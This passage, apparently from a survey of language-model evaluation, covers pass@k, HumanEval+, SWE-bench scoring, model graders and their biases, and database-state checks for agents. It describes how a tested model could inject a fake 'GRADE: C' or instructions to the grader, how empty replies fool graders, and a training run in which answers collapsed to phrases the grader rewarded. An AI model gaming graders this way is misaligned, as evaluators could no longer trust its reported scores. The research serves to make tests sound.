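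The score depends heavily on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure assumes that somebody can recognise a working program among the 100. HumanEval uses its hidden tests for this, but a programmer waiting for a suggestion has no such tests. Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to select an attempt, but 44.5% when the selected attempt was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Evaluators of agents later added a measure called pass^k for users who need every attempt to succeed.

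### EvalPlus and the shortage of tests

Passing the tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in order for HumanEval's inputs, so the program passed. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

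Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests automatically. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asked it for difficult new ones. ChatGPT produced about 30. A program then made roughly 1,000 more by making small changes to inputs, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. EvalPlus ran the reference solution on each input to find the correct output.

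Some inputs are unfair to test. If a function is meant for positive numbers, the problem may leave open what it should do with −3, so two correct programs can give different outputs. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that an input had to meet, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that broke them. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

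These are the results for five of the 26 models, with one attempt per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |

GPT-4 lost 12 points, or 20 problems. Phind-CodeLlama moved from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead, out of 164. This is weak evidence that Phind-CodeLlama is better at programming, but it does show that some models had more false passes than others.

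Which tests were used mattered more than how many. Liu and colleagues also looked for a small selection of tests that would catch nearly as many errors as the full set. Tests chosen to exercise every branch of the reference solution lowered GPT-4's score only from 88.4% to 86.0%. Tests chosen because they had exposed wrong programs by other models lowered it to 78.7%, with fewer than 14 tests per problem. Models, at least those from the same period, evidently make similar mistakes.

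EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from HumanEval's reference solutions, and 18 of the 164 were defective. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests included a date that revealed the error. If EvalPlus had used that solution, it would have marked every correct program wrong, so Liu and colleagues first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

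HumanEval and HumanEval+ are now mainly research tools. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses both to test models in a study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to study how the wording of a prompt affects the code a model writes.

### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

HumanEval's problems take a few lines of code, but most professional programming means changing a large existing program. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from real changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. On GitHub, a project's files and their history form a *repository*. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*, and a developer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

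In one task, a user of the algebra program SymPy reports that a function crashes when it receives the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)". The model under test gets the report and the repository as it was before the fix. It has to produce a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this as a good task because the developer's test checks exactly the case in the report.

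Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which left 11,407. They split each one into the developer's tests and the developer's fix, which serves as the reference solution. Then they ran the tests without the fix and again with it, and sorted them by the results:

| Without the fix | With the fix | Name | Role in scoring |
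|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | FAIL_TO_PASS | must pass |
| passes | passes | PASS_TO_PASS | must pass |
| fails | fails | FAIL_TO_FAIL | none |
| passes | fails | PASS_TO_FAIL | none |

Each task needed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test to show whether the issue had been resolved. They also removed tasks whose tests, when run before the fix, stopped with an error typical of a missing name. Such a test may call a function that the developer added in the fix, so a model that gave the function another name would fail even if its solution was good. After these checks, 2,294 tasks remained.

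*SWE-Factory* (2025), which automates building such tasks in four programming languages, found the same problem. Some tests could not run before the fix because something they needed was missing, and including those tests would understate what models can do.

To score an attempt, the harness goes through these steps:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs the software.
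2. It adds the developer's tests, which the model has not seen.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the harness tries to repair its formatting and applies it again.
4. It runs the tests and records which ones pass.
5. It counts the task as resolved if every FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS test passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed.

The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. Most of the tests therefore check whether the model broke anything that worked before, and often only one checks whether it resolved the issue.

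### A check on changed files

HumanEval's scorer runs a function the model wrote as its answer, while SWE-bench's scorer runs an existing project after the model has changed its files. The reference solutions change an average of 33 lines in projects that average 438,000 lines, so other people wrote nearly all the code in the repository. The score doesn't depend on anything the model writes about its patch. This makes SWE-bench an early form of state check, applied to source code instead of a shop's database.

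The two sets of tests correspond to the two requirements for such a check. FAIL_TO_PASS tests cover the postcondition, that the requested change happened. They fail on the unchanged code, so an empty patch cannot pass them. PASS_TO_PASS tests cover part of the frame condition, that everything else stayed as it was. But the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that is tested in another file or not tested at all. The tests also don't show whether maintainers would want to merge the patch.

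### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In the first results, Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper's abstract, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose some files, and the model had to write a patch from those without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. More than half of its 2,281 patches failed before any test ran, because the harness could apply only 988, and 302 of those needed repair. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the developer had edited, it resolved 4.8%.

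A SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, and scaffolds improved quickly. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 easier tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files to 28.3% with a later one.

In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's developers released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that software developers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it with the best-performing scaffold, compared with 16% on the full set. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, since the same model did so much better on one.

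By February 2026 the best score on the Verified set was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reporting the score, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. In June, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a review of the Anthropic model, put the model's score at 95%. OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

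The scoring method has outlasted these sets of tasks. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still applies the 2023 rule that one failed test fails the whole attempt. The repositories now run in containers with fixed software versions, so that repeated runs give the same result. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, lists successor task sets that cover other programming languages, issues that include images, new features and longer tasks.

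Newer collections of such tasks can be much harder than the Verified set. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) gathers tasks in many programming languages and reports results on 60 tasks in each of several of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 36.1% in Python and 15.0% in Go. With 60 tasks per language the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for Python runs from 24% to 48%.

Comparing pass@3 with pass@1 shows how consistently a model solves the tasks it can solve. In Python, Opus 4.5's pass@3 was 36.7%, barely above its pass@1. The percentages fit three attempts per task, which means that it solved 22 tasks at least once and succeeded on 65 of its 66 attempts at them, so more attempts would hardly have helped. In Go, its pass@3 was 25%, so it solved 15 tasks at least once but succeeded on only 27 of its 45 attempts at them.

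## Models as graders of open-ended answers, from 2023

Hidden tests score a patch by running it, which isn't possible with an essay. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical request to a chat assistant, which is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Two excellent posts may share almost no phrases, so neither exact match nor BLEU could score them fairly.

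Tests with short answers miss much of what makes an assistant useful. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%, but its average mark for open-ended conversation rose from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10. GPT-4 gave the marks as a *model grader*, a language model that judges another model's answers. People can also grade the answers, but they are slower and cost much more.

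### From prompt to verdict

Inspect's built-in grader shows the usual procedure. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, it works as follows:

1. The scorer fills in a template with the question, the answer, a criterion and some instructions. The criterion comes from the task's target, for example "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France."
2. The scorer sends this prompt to the grader. The instructions ask the grader to reason first and then end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The evaluator can also allow a grade for partly correct answers.
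3. A pattern finds the last grade in the grader's reply. The scorer records the grade and keeps the whole reply as an explanation, or leaves the attempt unscored if there is no grade to find.

*scorer model*, the code of an R version of this grader, preserves an earlier template, which simply asks "Does the submission meet the criterion?"

The tested model controls part of this prompt. Its answer could contain a counterfeit "GRADE: C", or a fake marker that appears to end the answer, followed by instructions to the grader. Taking the last grade helps against the counterfeit grade. Inspect counters fake markers by putting a random code on the real ones and instructing the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. It generates the code after the model has answered, so the model cannot copy it. Because the code makes every grading prompt different, scoring the same attempts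 again may not reproduce the grades exactly. If the evaluator does not choose a grader, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers.

Graders are more consistent when the criterion is specific. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing coding agents, gives "The code should use proper error handling" as a bad example, because two reviewers would apply it differently. A better criterion lists which calls need protection and what should happen after each kind of error. This matters even more when the grader is a model. If a model writes incorrect code because it doesn't know a software library, its grader probably doesn't know the library either, and a vague criterion lets the grader apply its own wrong idea of correct usage. Microsoft recommends short checklists, with a separate pass, fail or "does not apply" verdict for each item. PaperBench's rubrics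 are a much larger, weighted version of the same idea. Microsoft also now uses ordinary code to add up the scores, because the grader's totals looked plausible but were wrong.

### Marking one answer or comparing two

A grader can mark a single answer or choose the better of two. Choosing is often easier than giving a mark out of 10, and each model gets a *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins. But a win rate does not show whether the answers were good, and the number of pairs of models grows quickly, from 15 for 6 models to 1,225 for 50. Marking single answers scales better, but it can miss small differences, and the marks may shift when the evaluator changes the grader.

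In either case the evaluator can add a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helps on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it received a reference answer. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, written without seeing the other answers. So GPT-4 could often solve the problem, but a wrong answer in the prompt misled it.

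### The MT-Bench study

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each has a follow-up question. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. These are the agreement rates for the first question of each conversation:

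| Comparisons counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those without a tie | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's headline result, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, comes from the second row, which leaves out more than a third of the comparisons. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was far better. The set included both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so many of its pairs were easy to judge. The study shows that GPT-4 could stand in for one more human voter on questions like these, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could tell two good models apart.

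When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The judgements may have included points that people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

The study also measured three biases:

- **Position.** The graders compared two similar answers by GPT-3.5 in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 for only 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.
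- **Length.** The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 21 times, and GPT-4 did so twice.
- **Own style.** Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion.

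### Graders in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench and two other sets of comparisons. One of these, JudgeBench, consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The agreement figures below leave out ties. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 0.5 when the grader sees every pair in both orders, and it ranges from 0 (ideal) to 0.5 (worst).

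| Grader | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, the 2026 models are barely ahead of GPT-4o, from 2024. The test probably limits their scores, because its labels are human preferences and people agree with each other only about 81% of the time. JudgeBench shows large progress. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported 56.6% for a GPT-4o grader with a different prompt, not much better than guessing. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have lowered their scores.

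Norman and colleagues warn that chance inflates raw agreement, so they report Cohen's κ, a measure much like the π used for answer matching. Claude Opus 4.6 has 84.8% raw agreement with people on MT-Bench but a κ of only 0.49. Chance cannot explain most of that drop. With three equally common outcomes (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78. The drop probably arises because κ includes the ties that the raw figure leaves out. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a κ of 0.49 by the same calculation. Current graders seem good at picking the better answer when people see a clear difference, but much worse at predicting when people will see none.

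The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between graders' verdicts and the difference in length, at most 0.010 for any grader. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers, on a scale where 0 is neutral and positive values favour the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, which suggests that length bias now depends on the grader. Padding is the better test of length bias, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also differ in quality. *Judging the Judges* had mixed results on whether graders favour their own family of models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three of the older biases in graders of answers about images, and length was a bigger problem than position.

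An evaluator can estimate such biases as part of the evaluation. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single statistical model that predicts each score from whether a person or a model graded the answer, which system wrote it and how long it is. The evaluator can use this to check, for instance, whether the model grader rewards length more than the human graders do.

### Empty answers that pass

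Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a cruder failure by accident. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, which compared each answer with a reference and rewarded matches. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Solution", and the grader kept marking them correct.

They then submitted ten such replies to a range of graders. None of the replies contains an answer, so every pass is a false pass. These are the pass rates for four of them on a set of questions from many subjects:

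| Reply | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 76.8% | 49.7% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 59.8% | 70.5% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The graders were given the reference answer, so this is also a weakness of answer matching, which otherwise performs well. The two strongest graders nearly always rejected the empty replies on this set of questions, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another set. The study predates the models of late 2026, but an evaluator can easily repeat it with any grader. Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated the problem by training a grader on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. Removing the question from the grading prompt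 also helped a lot, but asking the grader to reason first or taking a majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

Sometimes the grading instructions themselves give high scores to empty answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a prompt for grading faithfulness, which means that an answer adds nothing the source material does not support. Under this prompt, an evasive reply with no information counts as faithful by default. That is a sensible reading of faithfulness, but a model that evaded every question would get full marks for it, so the evaluator also needs a criterion for usefulness.

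### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Suppose a model really succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts. The grader's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of successes that it passes, and its *specificity*, *t*, is the share of failures that it fails. The pass rate it reports will on average be:

observed rate = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the successes that pass and the second counts the false passes. If *p* = 0.40, *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.90, then 400 of 1,000 attempts are successes, and the grader passes 380 of them. It also passes 60 of the 600 failures. The observed rate is 0.44, four percentage points above the true rate of 0.40.

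For a better model, the same grader's score is too low. If *p* is 0.90, the grader reports 0.865, because there are few failures it can wrongly pass and many successes it can wrongly reject. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 42.5 points, when the true gap is 50.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Here that is (0.44 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.34/0.85 = 0.40. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to correct disease rates for errors in a screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

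Researchers estimate *s* and *t* from human labels. Suppose people check another 200 attempts and find 80 successes and 120 failures. If the grader passes 76 of the 80 successes, *s* is 0.95, and if it fails 108 of the 120 failures, *t* is 0.90. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the estimate of *p*. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 1,000 graded attempts and these 200 labels give a 95% interval for *p* of about 34% to 46%. The 200 human labels alone would give about 33% to 47%, so in this example the grader narrows the interval only slightly.

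Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The correction didn't give a more precise estimate with any of the graders than using the same human labels directly on the test, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for graders, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Graders are also still useful during development, when it would be too expensive to have people label every new version.

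The correction still works if the share of successes in the 200 labelled attempts differs from the share in the test, as long as *s* and *t* stay the same. That condition can fail when an evaluator compares models. For example, two models might both succeed 40% of the time, but the second makes more convincing mistakes, so *t* is 0.90 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The observed rates are 44% and 50%. If the evaluator measured *s* and *t* on the first model only, the corrected rates are 40% and 47%, so the correction increases the false difference from 6 to 7 percentage points.

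*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe real case. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same *s* and *t* put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (*s* + *t* − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Using separate values for each model gave an interval for Gemma's lead of −64 to +53 points, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to show which model was better. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

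A grader this poor is an extreme case, but an evaluator cannot detect one from the raw scores alone. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *s* and *t* separately for every model in a comparison, and making weaker claims if *s* + *t* − 1 is low or differs between the models.

### Repeated grading and panels

A grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, especially a borderline one. Repeating the grading averages out this random variation. It can also reveal a badly written criterion, and Microsoft advises rewording any criterion that the same output sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

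Repeating the grading cannot remove an error that the grader makes every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent grader tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the worst position bias. Swapping the order of the answers deals with that bias, and the correction formula can correct a constant tendency to be too generous or too strict.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed grading with a panel of different models instead of a single one. Inspect supports this, and UK AISI counts a grade only if more than half of the panel returns it. A panel can outvote one member's bias, such as a preference for its own style. If three graders were each right 92% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

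In practice their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Their average accuracy was 92%, but the majority was right only 93.3% of the time. A standard formula converts the average correlation *r* between the errors of *n* graders into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

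With *r* = 0.56, the three graders are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. On one set of 1,000 items, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set, the best member scored 84.2% and beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority views.

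Adding more varied graders makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weak open models to a panel of six strong ones. The effective number of independent graders doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the best three graders. Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a few human labels are a better check than a fourth or fifth grader.

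### What the reply leaves out

All these methods depend on the grader's prompt containing enough evidence to judge the attempt. It usually does for an essay, because the essay is the whole work, but it often doesn't for code, and Microsoft advises building and running the project as well.

It doesn't for the agent that handles order 118 either, because the correct, empty and excess attempts all end with "Done". A grader that sees only the customer's request and this reply would pass the same share *v* of successes and failures. Its sensitivity would be *v* and its specificity 1 − *v*, so *s* + *t* − 1 would be 0 and the correction would divide by zero. Adding more graders would not help, because they would all see the same request and reply.

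Evaluators have since given graders more resources, including the transcript and tools for opening files. But the most direct way to check whether the agent cancelled order 118 is to look in the shop's database.

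## Checking the state of the environment after an agent acts, from 2023

To score an agent by looking in the shop's database, an evaluator needs a definition of success that refers to the database and not to the agent's messages. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, give one for agents that work with everyday software such as email and calendars. The environment begins in a starting state *s*₀, which covers every stored file, record and setting. The agent's actions change it step by step until the agent stops, which leaves a final state *s*ₜ. Each task has a set *A* of acceptable final states, and the attempt succeeds if

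*s*ₜ ∈ *A*

For order 118, *A* contains one state, apart from details such as timestamps: order 118 is cancelled, $50 is on the card, and order 119 is open. The empty and excess attempts both end outside *A*, so this definition covers both the postcondition and the frame condition. It doesn't restrict the steps the agent takes.

Nobody can list all the acceptable states of a computer, so designers write a program that decides whether a given final state is acceptable. Benchmarks differ mainly in which parts of the state this program reads and what it compares them with.

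### Rewards in simulated web pages

Checking the state of the environment after an agent acts is older than language-model agents. MiniWoB, from 2017, is a collection of small simulated web pages on which an agent has to do a task such as clicking a particular button or filling in a form. Code in the page calculates a reward from the result, and researchers used these rewards to train agents. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 125 tasks in the extended version, MiniWoB++, each with its own check. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists MiniWoB++ as checking what the agent achieved, but not as realistic or as covering the variety of things people do online.

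*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still puts the check in the page, but builds its pages from the menus, tables and sliders of modern web software. One page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to late payments in euros and click "Apply". The check requires both filters on Invoices, no filters on the other two tables, and a click on the right "Apply" button. An agent that chooses the filters without applying them fails, because the check reads only the *committed* state, which is the state after the agent has confirmed its choices. Since the answer and the agent's working area share a page, Guan and colleagues had to keep the target values out of everything the agent can read.

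### WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena replaced the toy pages with working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Evaluators run the sites on their own machines and can reset them, so every agent starts from the same state. Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates.

When a task asks for information, the scorer requires an exact match, looks for a required phrase in the reply, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the reply means the same as the target. The GPT-4 check handles questions such as how long it takes to walk and to drive between two places, where a phrase search would find both durations even if the agent had swapped them.

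When a task changes a site, the scorer runs a program with two parts. The first, a *locator*, fetches the relevant content through a database query, the site's programming interface or a script on a web page. The second compares this content with required text. In one task, the agent has to ask on the forum whether a person needs a car in New York. The locator fetches the address and text of the newest post. The address must contain "/f/nyc", the forum for New York, and the text must contain "a car in NYC". This check accepts many wordings of the question, but it also accepts "I just sold a car in NYC", and it would not detect if the agent had deleted somebody else's post while doing the task.

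Later benchmarks kept this design. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses the same kinds of checks for more tedious browser tasks, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tests agents on WebArena-Verified, an audited re-release of the original tasks.

Desktop software is harder to check because every program stores its data differently. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can restore to a saved state. Its scorer works in three steps:

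1. The harness prepares the machine, for example by saving an open file or restarting a program.
2. A *getter* function fetches the evidence, such as a file, a setting or the text in a window.
3. An *evaluator* function compares the evidence with the expected result.

One task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser. The getter copies Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine, and the evaluator checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. If that is the only check, an agent that deletes every cookie also passes, even though the user then has to log in to other sites again.

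If the harness first saves a document that the agent left unsaved, the agent gets credit for work that a user might have lost. ComponentBench instead marks uncommitted work as failed.

Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions, compared with five in WebArena by their count. For the email program Thunderbird, they sometimes had to use reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information. Writing and testing each task's check took about two hours. Other members of the team then reviewed each task three times, partly to see whether the check accepted different correct solutions.

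### τ-bench, AppWorld and unwanted changes

τ-bench compares the entire database, so it needs no separate test for each thing that should stay the same. Every task comes with reference actions. The harness applies them to a fresh copy of the database, and the result is the only one the scorer accepts. The score is a product:

score = (database identical: 0 or 1) × (required facts in the replies: 0 or 1)

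In one task by Yao and colleagues, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one, so the agent should return the bottle, refund a particular credit card and leave the rest of the order alone. Its replies must also contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything, because reading doesn't change the database. But the text check doesn't test which amount belongs to which option, so an agent that swaps them in its explanation still passes if it then returns the bottle.

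AppWorld's scoring falls between WebArena's keyword checks and τ-bench's complete comparison. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, including versions of Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, and that its designers hand-wrote assertions about the final database. Abrich describes the assertions for a task in which the agent must collect people's shares of the cost of a work dinner. They check the agent's answer, which database tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing payment request, and whether each new request asks the right person for the right amount.

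These tests cover many unwanted changes, yet they passed the attempt that sent one coworker the same request twice. Their code stores new requests under the recipient's name, so a second request to the same person overwrites the first before the comparison. Abrich added an assertion to this task and a similar one to a music queue task, each requiring the right number of new records. The new versions rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct attempts. However, both the old and new versions of the music queue test passed an earlier attempt in which an agent added the right songs to the queue and then started playing music, which nobody had requested.

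WorkArena uses a script in the web page to detect edits outside the requested fields. The script stores its warning in the page, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the warning before the scorer reads it. Running the check after every field entry helps, but Abrich found that it still missed extra text fields when they were filled in last. A version that stored the warning outside the page rejected all 12 faulty attempts and passed all 12 correct ones.

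Abrich proposes a complete comparison for every task because it avoids both problems. This suits a small simulated shop, but programs on a real desktop constantly write logs, caches and window positions, so the designers would have to list many differences to ignore.

### Tests inside a container

An agent that works on the command line may leave behind a compiled program, a trained model or a running server. Terminal-Bench gives each task its own container and checks the result there. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as consisting of a written instruction, the files that build the container, a set of tests and a reference solution. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks that people wrote and verified, including compiling code, configuring systems and debugging.

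This extends the method of SWE-bench from a repository to a whole machine. A test can open a file, start a program or send a request to a server, and the agent can use any language or tool to complete the task. Designers can run the reference solution to confirm that at least one correct result passes. By default, the tests check less for unwanted changes, since a test suite for a compiled program won't check the files in another folder unless its writer thought to add that check.

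The benchmark was still hard in mid-2026. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, using the benchmark's own simple scaffold, solved 21 of 36 selected tasks. A task's difficulty also depends on the container's resources, because a slow build can run out of time. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) therefore kept each task's original processor and memory limits and averaged three attempts per task.

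### A check for order 118

A check for the invented shop can list every difference between the database before and after the attempt, and compare that list with what the customer asked for:

```
before = database at the start of the attempt
after  = database when the agent stopped

changes = every field that differs between before and after
remove timestamps from changes

required = {
    order 118, status:  "open" -> "cancelled"
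    gift card, balance: 10 -> 50
}

missing  = entries of required that are not in changes
unwanted = entries of changes that are not in required

pass if missing and unwanted are both empty
```

The three attempts give these results:

| Attempt | Missing | Unwanted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | none | pass |
| Empty | order 118 cancelled, balance 50 | none | fail |
| Excess | none | order 119: "open" -> "cancelled" | fail |

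An agent that pays the refund twice also fails. The balance goes from 10 to 90 instead of 50, so the required change is missing and the agent has made an unwanted one.

The check misses anything the agent undoes. If the agent cancels order 119 and then reopens it, the two copies of the database match and the attempt passes, although the customer may have received two alarming emails. If the shop stored sent emails in its database, the check would catch them among the changes. The check could also miss real damage if the line that removes timestamps removed too much, such as everything in the order history.

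### Several acceptable results

If the customer had not named the gift card, a refund to the original payment method would also be acceptable. The simplest way to allow for both refunds is to store a list of required changes for each acceptable result and pass an attempt that exactly matches any one of the lists. An attempt that makes unwanted changes still fails, but this method works only if the designers can think of every acceptable result.

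If a task has too many acceptable end states to list, the check has to test conditions instead. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks across several devices, does this for a shopping app. Its checks specify which items must and must not be in the basket, and they also cover the basket's size, the address and the payment method. Anything the checks do not cover can vary. The designers therefore have to anticipate likely unwanted changes, whereas a comparison of the complete state would also catch changes they had not thought of.

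### Tasks the agent should refuse

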